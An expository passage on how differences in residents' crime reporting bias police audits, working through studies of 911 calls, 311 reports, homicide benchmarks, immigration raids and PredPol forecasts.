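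The duplicates help because the first report establishes that a problem exists. From then on, the number of further reports depends on how readily people report it. If three more reports of a fallen tree arrive over the next six days, residents are reporting it at a rate of 0.5 a day. The method assumes that they were reporting at the same rate before the first report came in. The average wait between the tree falling and the first report is then 1 ÷ 0.5, or two days. For many incidents of the same type, the calculation is:

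reports per day = all reports after the first ÷ all days observed after the first report

The calculation should also include incidents that nobody reports again. Adding a second tree, which gets no further reports in four days, lowers the rate to 3 reports in 10 days, or 0.3 a day, and raises the average delay to 3.3 days.

The analyst stops counting reports when an inspector or work crew deals with the problem, or after a fixed limit (100 days in the main analysis). The stopping rule must not determine the result. For example, an analyst who always stopped just before the second report would find no further reports, however quickly residents were reporting the problem.

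Liu and colleagues applied the method to 81,638 problems with New York street trees, reported between 2017 and 2020. They estimate that residents took an average of 2.2 days to report a hazardous tree in Manhattan and 4.3 days for a similar one in Queens. Reporting was about 6% faster for each standard deviation increase in the white share of residents, and about 4% slower for each such increase in the Black share. In the model, roughly two-thirds of the problems, such as personal requests for pruning, could never attract a second report, so the estimated speeds come from the remaining third.

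Liu and colleagues tested their method on trees damaged by Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York around noon on 4 August 2020. Because the time of the storm is known, the delay before each tree was reported can be roughly calculated. They sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, and the groups' average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88. For single incidents the correlation was only 0.20. The method is therefore much better at comparing groups than at estimating the delay for a single incident, and an audit only needs to compare groups.

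Liu and colleagues studied Chicago using reports of problems with streets, lights and water from 2019 to 2022. Reporting was about 2% slower for each standard deviation increase in the Black share of residents and 6% faster for each one in the Hispanic share. For each standard deviation increase in income, reporting was about 5% slower in Chicago but about 5% faster in New York. An auditor can't assume that a pattern in one city holds in another. It is even less safe to assume that people who report potholes promptly also report assaults, since they may trust the streets department but not the police.

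### Using repeated reports on 911 calls

Liu and colleagues think the method could work on emergency calls about incidents with several independent witnesses. A street fight or a loud alarm might qualify, but a burglary usually doesn't, because one household discovers it and makes one call.

The method also requires callers to act independently. The first call about a street fight might reach police equally soon in two areas. In one, neighbours then tell each other that police are on the way, and only one more person phones. In the other, three more people phone in the same time. The method would wrongly estimate that people in the second area report three times as fast.

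This method requires dispatchers to keep duplicate calls and mark which ones concern the same incident. Hagan and colleagues removed matching calls of the kind it needs from their Chicago data, but a match on date and offence alone doesn't show that different people called.

Even then, a reporting speed isn't a reporting rate. If people report at a constant rate λ and an incident lasts for time T, the chance that anyone reports it before it ends is:

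share reported = 1 − e^(−λT)

If reports of an ongoing problem arrive at an average rate of 0.5 a day in one area and 0.25 a day in another, a problem that lasts four days has an 86% chance of being reported in the first area and a 63% chance in the second, a ratio of 1.37. For a problem that lasts an hour, the ratio is almost exactly 2. An auditor would therefore need to know how long incidents last as well as how quickly people report them.

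Gunfire lasts seconds and calls about it come in a burst, so a model with a constant rate of calls doesn't fit. The number of callers per incident can still be used to estimate how many shootings go unreported. Liu and colleagues trace their idea to ecologists, who use repeat sightings to estimate how many species nobody has seen. If calls about each shooting follow a Poisson distribution (the usual model for independent events) with mean μ, the number of shootings with two calls divided by the number with one is μ ÷ 2. If 100 shootings drew one call and 20 drew two, μ is 0.4, and residents reported 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%, of all shootings. This assumes that every shooting is equally likely to attract calls. If some happen in empty lots and others outside busy bars, the true share is lower, because most of the repeat calls come from the busy places.

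### Homicide and car theft as checks

Police learn of nearly all homicides and most car thefts. An auditor can compare a less fully reported crime, such as burglary, with one of these. If police record a similar share of known burglaries everywhere, and every homicide, then:

A's recorded burglaries per homicide ÷ B's = reporting ratio × (A's actual burglaries per homicide ÷ B's)

The method works only if the term in brackets is 1. An area with 20 homicides and 400 recorded burglaries has 20 recorded burglaries per homicide, and one with 4 homicides and 200 recorded burglaries has 50. The method would therefore put the first area's reporting rate at 0.4 times the second's. If residents of the second area report 45% of burglaries, residents of the first would report only 18%. It is much more likely that the first area has fewer actual burglaries per homicide.

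There is no good reason to expect homicides and burglaries to rise and fall together. Many homicides grow out of arguments and feuds between people with guns, while burglars look for empty homes with something worth taking. A feud can double a neighbourhood's homicides in one summer without affecting its burglaries. Homicides are also so rare that an area averaging four a year will often have anywhere from one to eight in a given year.

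Homicide is a more sensible check on gun assaults, but even the share of shootings that are fatal varies from place to place. Carr and Doleac estimate that 1.0% of detected gunfire incidents in Oakland led to a homicide, against 0.5% in Washington. They suggest that the injuries or the time taken to reach a hospital may have differed. More false alarms in Washington would also produce such a gap. Within Washington, the figure ranged from 0.35% in District 7 to 0.80% in District 3, though there were so few deaths that this difference could be due to chance. An auditor who used homicides to estimate gunfire would wrongly conclude that Oakland had twice as much gunfire per detected incident as Washington.

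Car theft is common enough to give stable counts, and it is a property crime, like burglary. But an area where few people own cars will have few car thefts however many burglaries it has. Reporting may also be lower in poorer neighbourhoods if fewer owners there are insured against theft. If the reporting rate for car theft is between 65% and 85% in each of two areas, the ratio of the two rates could be anywhere from 0.76 to 1.31.

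Car theft figures can still show that a result depends on which crime the auditor uses. For example, mostly Black tracts might get 0.9 times as many patrol hours per recorded burglary as other tracts, but 1.3 times as many per recorded car theft. Their residents may report a larger share of burglaries than residents elsewhere do, or the tracts may have fewer car thefts for each burglary. The auditor can't tell which from these figures, but shouldn't report under-policing based on the burglary figure alone.

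Hospital records offer another count of violence that doesn't start with a 911 call. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counts deaths from death certificates and nonfatal injuries from emergency room records. Carr and Doleac point out that these data leave out shots that hit nobody and wounded people who avoid hospitals for fear of arrest. The data also cover whole cities, so an auditor comparing neighbourhoods would need records of where each patient was hurt, which may be far from both the hospital and the patient's home.

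## Checking whether reporting changed during the audit period

Many audits compare two periods, such as the year before and the year after a department introduces new patrol rules or prediction software. An auditor who compares an area with its own past doesn't need to know the area's reporting rate, as long as that rate stays the same. Otherwise, the auditor may mistake a change in residents' reporting for a change in policing.

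Suppose two groups of tracts, one mostly Latino and one mostly white, each have 100 burglaries and 1,000 patrol hours a year, and residents of both report half of their burglaries. Police spend 20 hours per recorded burglary in each. The next year, nothing changes except that residents of the mostly Latino tracts report only 40%. Police now spend 25 hours per recorded burglary there and still 20 in the mostly white tracts. The disparity ratio rises from 1 to 1.25, and the auditor would report that the department had started to over-police Latino areas. The correction is:

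true change in disparity ratio = observed change × change in reporting ratio

Each change is the later figure divided by the earlier one. The reporting ratio fell from 1 to 0.8, so its change is 0.8. Since 1.25 × 0.8 is 1, policing did not change.

If reporting had fallen to 40% in both groups, the disparity ratio would have stayed at 1. But an auditor who compared each group only with its own past would have found 25% more policing per recorded burglary in both. A citywide fall in reporting therefore distorts comparisons over time but not comparisons between neighbourhoods in the same period.

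### How to check

1. List the dates when reporting might have changed, for example because of publicised police violence, immigration raids, a police recruitment drive or a new way of coding calls. Do this before looking at the calls, because every series has bumps that somebody could later match to an event.
2. Plot weekly calls from the public for each offence and group of tracts, next to the same weeks in earlier years. Leave out events that officers logged themselves.
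3. Compare the calls with a count that doesn't depend on callers, such as people shot, automatic burglar alarms or gunshots that sensors detect.
4. Look at calls that distrust or fear should not affect, such as those about car accidents. If these fall too, the cause may be the phone system or the dispatch records.
5. Estimate the change in several ways, using straight and curved trends, short and long periods, and leaving out unusual weeks. Then repeat the analysis with randomly chosen dates to see how often chance produces a change as large.
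6. Convert the results into a change in the reporting ratio, and check whether it is large enough to alter the audit's conclusion.

### The Milwaukee dispute

A long dispute over 911 calls in Milwaukee shows why step 5 is necessary. In October 2004, off-duty white police officers beat Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man, outside a party. The *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* broke the story on 6 February 2005, with a photograph of Jude's swollen face on the front page. *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community* (Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk, 2016) tested whether the story made people less willing to report crime.

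"Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community" examines 911 calls in Milwaukee before and after a February 2005 newspaper story about police officers beating Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man. It counts weekly calls about crime and disorder in 596 small areas of about 1,000 residents each, from March 2004 to December 2005. It fits a straight trend to the weeks before the story, extends it past February 2005, and compares it with a curve fitted to the weeks after. The model adjusts for the month, lasting differences between areas, and the crimes police recorded each week. Residents made about 110,000 calls in the year after the story, about 22,200 fewer than the trend predicted. About 56% of that shortfall was in areas where at least two-thirds of residents were Black, and calls there stayed below the trend for more than a year.

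A change in reporting during the audit period would be a serious problem. If residents reported 17% fewer crimes and nothing else changed, patrol hours per recorded crime would rise by 20%.

Desmond and colleagues found that calls about car accidents increased after the Jude story, so a fault in the 911 system is an unlikely explanation for the drop in crime calls. Calls from Black neighbourhoods didn't change in the weeks after the beating, before the press reported it. Calls about crime also fell after news of another beating by a Milwaukee officer and after New York police killed Sean Bell in 2006, but they rose after a transit officer killed Oscar Grant in Oakland in 2009. After the Jude story, however, calls about violence fell temporarily in white neighbourhoods but not in Black ones.

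Zoorob, in *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?* (2020), found that the result depended on an outlier in the last week of data, 47 weeks after the story. Without that week, the same models show no statistically significant effect on the total number of calls or on calls about violence. Zoorob also tried models that don't use data from many weeks later to estimate what happened in February, and found no decline in Black neighbourhoods, white neighbourhoods or the city as a whole. The raw counts are also stable in the weeks around the story.

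One week can matter this much because the points at the ends of a series have the most influence on a fitted curve. Suppose an area has 100 calls a week for 46 weeks and 200 in the 47th. The best-fitting quadratic curve starts at 105, falls to about 96 in week 19 and climbs to 118 by the end, even though calls never fell.

In their reply, *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting* (2020), Desmond and colleagues accept that the outlier needed scrutiny and exclude it. They argue that the raw counts are misleading because the story appeared in February, when crime is at its lowest. Recorded crime then rose as the weather warmed, but calls stayed fairly flat until March. When they add average weekly temperature to the model, the decline is again statistically significant but much shorter, with calls returning to the expected level after a few months.

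Comparing calls with recorded crime gives weaker evidence of a change in reporting than it looks. Unreported crimes are missing from both counts, so the reporting rate cancels out, as it does in Hagan and colleagues' Chicago study. Fewer calls per recorded crime could instead mean that fewer people phone about the same incident, or that police record more of the crimes reported to them. Seligman (2016), in *Calling 911 in the Wake of Police Violence*, had already pointed out that the lost calls might have been several people's reports of one incident.

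Homicides are a better check because police learn of them whether or not anyone calls. Milwaukee had 87 homicides from March to August 2005, 32% more than in the same months of other years. If other violence rose as much, steady calls would mean that people were reporting a smaller share of it. But homicides can rise when other crimes don't. Chance may also have played a part, since this was the highest spring and summer total in seven years of data.

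Reporting may have declined for a few months, but the decline appears only in some models. The estimate of 22,200 lost calls is no longer supported, because the decline reported in the reply itself is much shorter. The finding that Black neighbourhoods accounted for most of the loss came from the same original models as that estimate, so an auditor shouldn't use it to correct police data for either group.

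In *Police Legitimacy and Citizen Coproduction* (2020), Zoorob later studied 25 well-publicised cases of police brutality in 22 cities. Trust in the police fell, but calls about assault, burglary, theft and gunshots remained steady. This makes a large, general drop in calling unlikely. The reporting rate could still have fallen, because calls would also stay steady if crime rose while people reported a smaller share of it.

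### Two studies of George Floyd's murder

A Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020, and a bystander's video led to protests across the country. Brantingham and colleagues looked for a sudden change in the number of calls. *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-profile Acts of Police Violence* (Ang, Bencsik and colleagues, 2024) divided calls by the number of gunshots that sensors detected. The two studies seem to disagree.

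| | Brantingham and colleagues | Ang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | Los Angeles and New York | Thirteen, including New York but not Los Angeles |
| Measure | Weekly calls per census tract | 911 calls per detected gunshot |
| Comparison | Trends just before and just after the murder | Averages for the 73 days before and after |
| Main result | More calls about violence in mostly Black New York tracts, no significant change in Los Angeles | More than 50% fewer calls per gunshot |

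In mostly Black tracts in New York, calls about violence rose briefly by about 0.5 a week (95% interval 0.24 to 0.73), a substantial increase given that the average New York tract had only about 1.4 such calls a week. When Brantingham and colleagues randomly reassigned the date of the murder 1,000 times, none of the false dates produced a rise that large.

The estimated change in mostly Black Los Angeles tracts is −0.7 calls a week, with an interval from −2.5 to 1.1. Only 14 tracts in the city had a Black majority. The average Los Angeles tract had about 2.9 calls about violence a week, so the data are consistent with anything from a collapse in calls to a clear increase. An auditor therefore can't assume from the lack of a significant change that reporting stayed the same.

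Neither result measures the reporting rate directly. As with the Chicago calls, calls can rise because crime has risen, even if residents report a smaller share of it. The method Brantingham and colleagues use depends on the conditions behind calls being much the same just before and just after the murder. But Ang and colleagues found that detected gunfire more than doubled across their 13 cities in the following weeks, while total calls fell by nearly 25%. The extra calls from mostly Black tracts in New York may reflect more violence rather than a greater willingness to report it.

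The fall of more than 50% in calls per gunshot has the opposite weakness, because it could have happened without any change in reporting. The main measure counts all police-related 911 calls, most of which have nothing to do with guns. An area might have one gunshot and 150 calls a day, with one of those calls about the gunshot. If a second gunshot prompts one more call, the total rises to 151 and calls per gunshot fall from 150 to about 76, even though residents reported both shots.

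A more relevant figure covers only calls about gunfire, which fell by 22% per detected gunshot, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 35%. Call centres describe gunfire in different ways, so Ang and colleagues could not identify all of these calls. Fireworks were also unusually common in the summer of 2020. The study excludes 4 July but not the surrounding weeks, so sensors may have counted some fireworks as gunshots, which would make reporting appear to fall further than it did. Calls about gunfire rose for about four weeks during the protests before a lasting decline, which is consistent with the brief increase in New York.

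Ang and colleagues' study may have detected a fall in police activity rather than in trust, according to an objection in City Journal, a conservative magazine. The researchers tested part of this objection by leaving out traffic stops and other events that officers start, and calls per gunshot still fell by more than half. Response times barely changed in the three cities where the researchers could measure them. They accept that less policing could have contributed to the rise in gunfire. Mikdash and Zaiour (2023) found no fall in police activity on the blocks around earlier police shootings in Minneapolis, but those cases received far less attention than Floyd's murder.

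Reporting by victims appears to have changed much less in the NCVS. Ang and colleagues analysed 8,287 crimes from the 2020 survey. The share that victims left unreported mainly because they distrusted the police was 1.6 percentage points higher after the murder, against an average of 12.8% for the year. The standard error is 0.8, so the increase is barely statistically significant. If nothing else changed, an increase of that size would lower a reporting rate of 40% to 38.4%. Bystanders who hear gunfire may have reacted more strongly than victims, but an auditor studying burglary has no reason to assume that reporting halved.

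Calls per gunshot fell by similar proportions in mostly white, mostly Black and mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods. If crime reporting followed the same pattern, the ratio of reporting rates between these groups changed little, and an audit comparing neighbourhoods within late 2020 would be safer than one comparing 2020 with 2019. But the study covers only neighbourhoods with gunshot sensors, which tend to be poorer than the rest of their cities.

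### Immigration enforcement

Immigration raids are more likely to change the reporting ratio, because they give some residents a reason to avoid the police that others don't have. The best evidence comes from Secure Communities, a federal programme that began in 2008 and checked the fingerprints of everyone booked into a local jail against immigration records. Counties joined at different times, largely for technical reasons, so Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst (2024), in *Community Engagement and Public Safety*, could compare counties already in the programme with those still waiting to join.

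The study used the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS), which also covers unreported crimes. After a county joined, the reporting rate among Hispanic victims fell by 9 percentage points from a starting level of 33%. Hispanic people's monthly risk of being a victim of crime rose by 16%, from 0.9% to about 1.05%. The number of crimes that victims reported did not change significantly, because the increase in crime offset the fall in the reporting rate. Reporting by non-Hispanic victims did not change.

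An auditor with only police files would have missed this. If actual crime in an area rises by 16% while recorded crime and patrol hours stay the same, patrol hours per recorded crime don't change, but patrol hours per actual crime fall by 14%.

Some people with legal status share this fear. Gonçalves and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which 28% of Latinos born in the United States and 70% of unauthorised immigrants said they were less likely to contact police after a crime because officers might ask about immigration status. An auditor therefore shouldn't limit the check to tracts with many recent immigrants.

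Studies that use only police data are harder to interpret. Researchers writing on Good Authority, a political science website, report that police cooperation with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) deters Latino communities from reporting crime. They compared recorded crime in 2016 and 2017 across counties, but a fall could also mean that there was less crime. *Immigration Enforcement and Community Policing*, from the Center for Immigration Studies, which campaigns for less immigration, cites a 2009 study of Collier County, Florida, that found no change in reporting patterns after sheriff's deputies began enforcing immigration law. The main weakness of this evidence is that the study used calls for service. The Secure Communities results show that such totals can stay steady while the reporting rate falls.

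Enforcement policy can also raise reporting. Ang and colleagues cite Jácome, who found that Hispanic residents of Dallas reported more crime after immigration authorities gave priority to violent offenders.

The federal operations of 2025 caused large, sudden drops in calls to the police. In Los Angeles, where the operations began in June, calls fell by 28% over two weeks compared with the same period in 2024, or about 1,200 fewer a day, according to Que Onnda's *ICE raids in Los Angeles provoke fear* (2025). In July, calls were still 5% lower than in July 2024. A 28% drop for two weeks could badly distort a comparison of one June with another, but it would barely affect an audit of annual totals because it removes only about 1% of a year's calls.

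The decline in calls may have causes other than fear of deportation. The Denver Gazette's *After ICE raids surged this summer, calls to LAPD plummeted* (2025) notes that it coincided with large street protests in downtown Los Angeles. Residents who stay at home to avoid agents or protests are also less likely to be robbed in the street or witness a crime.

Chicago's operation, Midway Blitz, began in September 2025. Firehouse's *9-1-1 Calls in Chicago Drop with Boost in ICE Patrols* (2025) carries a *Chicago Tribune* analysis of city data. From 1 September to 27 October, calls to 911 were 14% lower than a year earlier across the city and more than 21% lower in Little Village, a largely Mexican American neighbourhood. Calls from 1 January to 27 October were down 6%. If calls are spread evenly over the year, they were already about 4% below 2024 levels before the operation, and the decline became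 much steeper once it began.

Crime was falling too. The police district that contains Little Village had recorded 23 homicides by late October, 45% fewer than the year before, and shootings were down by 48%. Police usually learn of these crimes whether or not residents are willing to call, so violence really had fallen. But the figures also include North Lawndale and cover ten months rather than the two months of the operation, so we can't tell from them how much of the fall in calls from Little Village was due to less crime.

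The Department of Homeland Security credited the operation with a "historic" drop in violent crime (The Washington Times, 2025). Its figures included homicides and shootings. Fear of calling the police can't easily explain a drop in those crimes, but both were already falling before the agents arrived. The figures also included robberies, and recorded robberies would fall if frightened victims stopped calling the police.

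Residents and people who work with crime victims told the *Tribune* that immigrants were afraid to call the police. These accounts make a fall in reporting plausible but can't show its size. If police kept patrol hours the same, hours per 911 call would rise by about 27% in Little Village and 16% citywide, and an auditor might take the difference as a sign that police were targeting the neighbourhood. To avoid that mistake, the auditor could compare calls about shootings with the number of people shot, in mostly Latino tracts and elsewhere, before and after September 2025. Gunshot sensor data isn't available for this period because Chicago had stopped using the sensors a year earlier.

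### Policing that makes people report more

The policing that an audit or evaluation is meant to assess can also increase reporting. Under community policing, officers work with residents on local problems. Surveys show that it consistently improves opinions of the police, but research reviews have found no persuasive evidence that it reduces crime. *Are We Underestimating the Crime Prevention Outcomes of Community Policing?* (Weisburd, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) argues that those reviews are probably wrong, because residents who cooperate more with police also report more crime.

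For example, community policing might cut crime in an area from 100 to 90 incidents while the reporting rate rises from 40% to 45%. Police would hear of 40 crimes before and about 41 after, so a 10% fall in crime would look like a slight increase.

Weisburd and colleagues reanalysed a community policing experiment in Brooklyn Park, Minnesota, to find out which types of crime extra reporting affected most. They used a range of estimates from Brooklyn Park to adjust the results of earlier studies, which made community policing look considerably more effective. The argument is sound in principle, but the adjustment assumes that residents elsewhere responded much as they did in one Minnesota suburb. Attributing a rise in recorded crime to increased reporting will always make a programme look more successful, so the claim needs support from a victim survey or another count that doesn't depend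 on residents calling the police.

Levitt (1998), in *The Relationship Between Crime Reporting and Police*, asked whether having more officers leads to more reports. One analysis used surveys of about 10,000 households in each of 26 large cities in the early 1970s. Cities with 10% more officers per resident had burglary reporting rates about 0.9% higher and robbery reporting rates about 1.1% higher, after adjusting for the victims' characteristics and the amount of crime. Levitt found no sign of an increase for car theft, which most victims reported anyway. Only the robbery result was statistically significant.

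Cities with many officers may differ from other cities in ways that explain these results, so Levitt tried two other methods, one using national survey data from 1973 to 1991 and the other comparing recorded crimes with murders. On average, the three methods suggest that each additional officer leads people to report about five more serious crimes a year. Adding arrest rates to the city analysis made little difference, so the number of officers seems to matter more than the chance of an arrest.

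The effect of extra patrols on reporting is small enough that an audit of patrols can often ignore it. If Levitt's burglary estimate applied to patrols within a city, doubling patrol hours in a neighbourhood would raise burglary reporting by about 6%. If the actual number of burglaries stayed the same, patrol hours per recorded burglary would rise by 88% instead of 100%. But a 6% rise in reporting can hide a fall in crime. If the extra patrols cut burglary by 5%, recorded burglary would still rise by 1%.

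## Judging audits that treat recorded crime as the need for police

Published audits rarely account for differences in crime reporting. To judge how much that matters, a reader can ask what the benchmark is, who produces it, in which direction a plausible reporting gap would shift the result, and how large the gap would have to be to overturn that result.

### Recorded crime as a control

*Race, Crime, and Police Interaction* (MacDonald, 2021), a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston conference paper, estimates how far poverty and crime account for racial disparities in arrests in New York, Chicago and Los Angeles. MacDonald counts monthly arrests from 2014 to 2019 in each census block group, a part of a tract that usually has 600 to 3,000 residents. A regression adjusts for the year, the wider area (borough, ward or police division), an index of poverty and related disadvantages, and the number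 of crimes police recorded that month.

The table gives arrests per 100 block groups per month. Each column adds a control to those before it.

| City and group arrested | No controls | Area and year | Disadvantage | Recorded crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Black | 205 | 190 | 181 | 163 |
| New York, Hispanic | 146 | 127 | 120 | 110 |
| New York, white or other | 78 | 70 | 70 | 66 |
| Chicago, Black | 120 | 51 | 46 | 45 |
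| Chicago, Hispanic | 26 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Chicago, white or other | 15.7 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| Los Angeles, Black | 155 | 91 | 87 | 87 |
| Los Angeles, Hispanic | 249 | 220 | 212 | 208 |
| Los Angeles, white or other | 131 | 86 | 84 | 83 |

MacDonald describes the Black arrest rate in Chicago as 63% lower after controlling for disadvantage and crime, but the rate had already fallen from 120 to 51 before the model included either control. That fall doesn't mean wards explain most arrests. A regression of this type reproduces the overall average whatever controls it includes, so the lower figures are probably predictions for a block group with average characteristics. For example, if one ward has 230 arrests and another has 10, the average is 120, but the model's prediction for a place midway between them on its logarithmic scale is 48.

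The ratio of arrests between groups is more informative. In Chicago, police made 7.6 times as many arrests of Black people as of white or other people. The ratio falls to 5.7 after adjusting for ward and year, 5.1 after adding disadvantage and 5.0 after adding recorded crime. In New York, adjusting for recorded crime lowers the ratio from 2.6 to 2.5. These ratios compare arrest counts and don't adjust for the size of each group's population. In Los Angeles, for example, the ratio is only 1.2 before any controls, although Black people made up about 29% of arrests and 10% of residents.

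The benchmark is crime recorded by police, so higher reporting in mostly Black block groups would make the remaining disparity look too small, and lower reporting would make it look too large.

Neither error could be large in this model. Each additional recorded offence raises the expected number of Black arrests in Chicago by 1.6%. Suppose two block groups have the same amount of crime, but police record 15 offences a month in one and 10 in the other because residents of the first report more. Expected arrests would be only 8% higher in the first. No plausible reporting gap could eliminate a fivefold disparity through an effect this small.

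However, the result is insensitive to reporting only because the control for crime is weak. The average Chicago block group had about 10 recorded offences a month, so 10% more crime means one more offence a month, which goes with only about 1.6% more Black arrests. A lasting 10% difference in crime would probably affect arrests much more. A few extreme places may be lowering the estimate. One block group had 19,300 recorded offences over the six years, 28 times the average, and even at 1.6% per offence the model predicts about 60 times as many arrests there as in an average block group. The disparity that remains after the adjustment is therefore a poor guide to how much of the original disparity crime explains.

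Chicago's public crime file, which MacDonald used, also contains drug offences, so the benchmark partly reflects police activity.

MacDonald calls the choice of benchmark a primary challenge for this research and accepts that most ways of deciding who is at risk of a police stop don't support credible conclusions. The paper argues for using recorded crime because departments deploy officers according to crime counts and calls for service, and it does not present recorded crime as a measure of actual crime. This deployment practice is a good reason to use recorded crime when explaining where police go, but it doesn't show that an area needs the policing it gets.

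The paper also calculates that Black arrests in Chicago would fall by 25% if the top 5% of block groups had the arrest rate of a typical one. This shows how concentrated arrests are, but the figure would be the same whether crime or heavy patrols caused the concentration.

A separate analysis of street stops in New York is less affected by reporting gaps between neighbourhoods. In 2013, police made 1.28 stops of Black people per recorded crime on the average census block, compared with 0.59 stops of white or other people. By 2015, after the department cut back on stops, the figures were 0.63 and 0.44. Both groups' stops on a block are divided by the same crime count, so the block's reporting rate largely cancels out of the comparison. The amount of crime on the block largely cancels out too, and the result doesn't show whether Black people were stopped more often than their numbers on the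 street or their behaviour would explain.

### Homicides as the measure of need

An auditor who uses homicides to measure need avoids most of the reporting problem. In *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence* (2023), Chen, Christensen and colleagues did this for 21 large US cities. They also measured policing with smartphone locations from February to November 2017 instead of police records.

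They assumed that a phone belonged to a patrol officer if it was in a police station on at least five days in a month and moved as it would during a shift, from home to the station, around the city, back to the station and then home. This gave them 9,833 officers. They added up the hours these officers spent in each block group, leaving out phones moving faster than 50 miles per hour.

Before adjustment for need, their estimates imply that police would spend about 67% more time in an entirely Black block group than in an entirely white one in the same city. The difference falls to 40% after they control for the number of homicides in 2016, distance to the nearest homicide, population, income, education and, as a measure of community ties, the share of census forms that residents returned.

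Chen and colleagues conclude that need for police explains about 35% of the disparity. Because they added all the controls together, this figure doesn't show how much of the disparity is due to violence. Some of the controls may not measure need. For instance, police spent more time in neighbourhoods with more college graduates when the other controls were held constant. In New York, adding the controls increased the estimated difference from 21% to 78%.

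They defend using homicides because homicide records are, in their view, the most accurate crime records and the least likely to depend on police presence. They also cite Levitt's evidence that homicides rise and fall with other crimes, but call the measure "imperfect and sparse". The average block group had 0.15 homicides in 2016, so at least 84% had none. Many of these must have had robberies and burglaries that the homicide count misses. As with any noisy measure of crime, the regression may then attribute to race some policing that is due to crime.

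Using homicides from 2013 to 2016 reduces the noise, and the difference in police time falls from 64% to 31%. Chen and colleagues regard the two results as similar. They also argue that police shouldn't necessarily respond to old homicides, since failing to update patrols as violence changes could itself be a form of bias. That objection is reasonable if the extra years measure past violence, but if they mainly improve the estimate of current violence, 31% is closer to the truth.

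Unequal reporting hardly affects the homicide count, but it can affect police time, because officers go where people call them. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining disparity to decisions by commanders and officers. Their model doesn't include 911 calls, so residents' decisions about whether to call could explain some of it too. If police time rose in proportion to calls, residents of entirely Black areas would have to report 1.4 times as large a share of crimes to account for the whole 40%. A ratio of 1.18, the pooled national figure for Black and white victims of violence, would account for about half. The true effect is probably smaller, because officers also patrol and do other work without being called.

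The study controls for the total number of calls to New York's 311 line, which residents use for complaints and requests to the city. This barely changes the estimate for Black neighbourhoods, but removes about 60% of the extra police time in Hispanic ones. However, 311 calls also have a reporting problem, as Liu and colleagues' study of New York's street trees showed.

Police hours can also serve as a benchmark for arrests. In six cities, including Chicago, Chen and colleagues estimate that, after adjusting for the same controls, extra police time accounts for 57% of the additional arrests in neighbourhoods with more Black residents, and more arrests per hour account for the other 43%. Unreported crimes don't distort the count of hours, but reporting could still affect the result. A caller can often tell officers who committed the crime, so areas where people call more may have more arrests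 per hour even if officers behave the same everywhere.

### Residents as the benchmark

*Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), an investigation by The Markup and Gizmodo, examined 5.9 million forecasts by PredPol, a predictive policing program whose maker later renamed itself Geolitica. The forecasts covered 38 police agencies between 2018 and 2021. Each forecast marked a 500-foot-wide square for officers to patrol when they had time.

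The Markup (2021) compares residents of the 5% of block groups with the most predictions to the population of the whole city or county. The Black share of residents was higher in those block groups in 25 of the 38 jurisdictions, the Latino share in 21 and the white share in only 8. The share of low-income households was higher in 27.

The benchmark is therefore the number of residents, which comes from the Census Bureau. A reporting gap can't change who lived in the targeted areas. But the comparison doesn't show whether those areas had more predictions than their crime justified. Surya Mattu, one of the journalists, acknowledged in an interview with Numlock News that crime isn't spread evenly across a city.

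The Markup justifies using residents as a benchmark by arguing that frequent contact with police can harm people whatever the reason for it. It cites a study of extra policing in New York that found worse educational performance among Black boys in the targeted areas. Population is a sensible benchmark for judging whom more patrols would affect, but an auditor who wants to know whether the patrols match need also has to estimate crime.

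PredPol's chief executive replied that areas received more predictions because people there were "reporting crimes at a higher rate". But the software can't distinguish more crime from a greater willingness to report it, and only more crime means an area needs more patrols.

The journalists answered with national survey findings. In 2020, police learned of only 40% of violent crimes and less than a third of property crimes. White victims were less likely than Black or Latino victims to report violence, and people earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12% less often than those earning $25,000 or less. The Markup concludes that the predictions would reflect these differences. This is plausible, though the racial figures cover violent crime, and police also used PredPol to forecast burglaries and car crime. The income pattern has not been stable in more recent surveys.

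A small difference in reporting could have a large effect on the predictions. In Elgin, a Chicago suburb, PredPol made 2,900 predictions over 29 months for a low-income housing complex and 154 for a mostly white area about four miles away, a ratio of 19 to 1. Reporting rates wouldn't have to differ nearly that much to produce such a ratio, because such software ranks places and marks only the highest-ranked. Suppose two squares each have 20 burglaries, and residents report 11 in one and 10 in the other. A program that marks the square with more reports will choose the first every day. An auditor therefore can't correct the number of predictions by multiplying it by a reporting ratio.

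PredPol's chief executive also said the company used crimes reported by "the victims themselves". Police departments didn't always use the software that way. Elgin's deputy police chief said incidents leading to arrests at the housing complex went into the software along with 911 calls. Some of those arrests were for trespassing and outstanding warrants. Four agencies used PredPol to forecast drug crimes, against the company's advice. In these cases, police activity could have led to predictions even if no resident had called.

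In a 2018 study, PredPol's founders estimated that the software would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. They designed a version that spread patrols more evenly, but its forecasts matched later crime reports less well. The company didn't adopt it, saying that it would reduce protection where victimisation was highest. But if some neighbourhoods report a larger share of their crimes than others, crime reports can't establish whether it would. The more even version might instead have sent more patrols to victims who don't call the police.

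### Arrests per recorded offence

Some audits start with crimes that police know about and measure how often they lead to an arrest. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states from 2007 to 2016, each with one victim and one offender. Police made an arrest in 56% of incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender.

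The last column of this table gives the break-even reporting ratio. If people report crimes by Black offenders at more than this multiple of the rate for crimes by white offenders, Black offenders have the higher arrest rate per actual crime.

| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested | Black ÷ white | Break-even reporting ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 0.53 | 1.89 |
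| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 0.75 | 1.33 |
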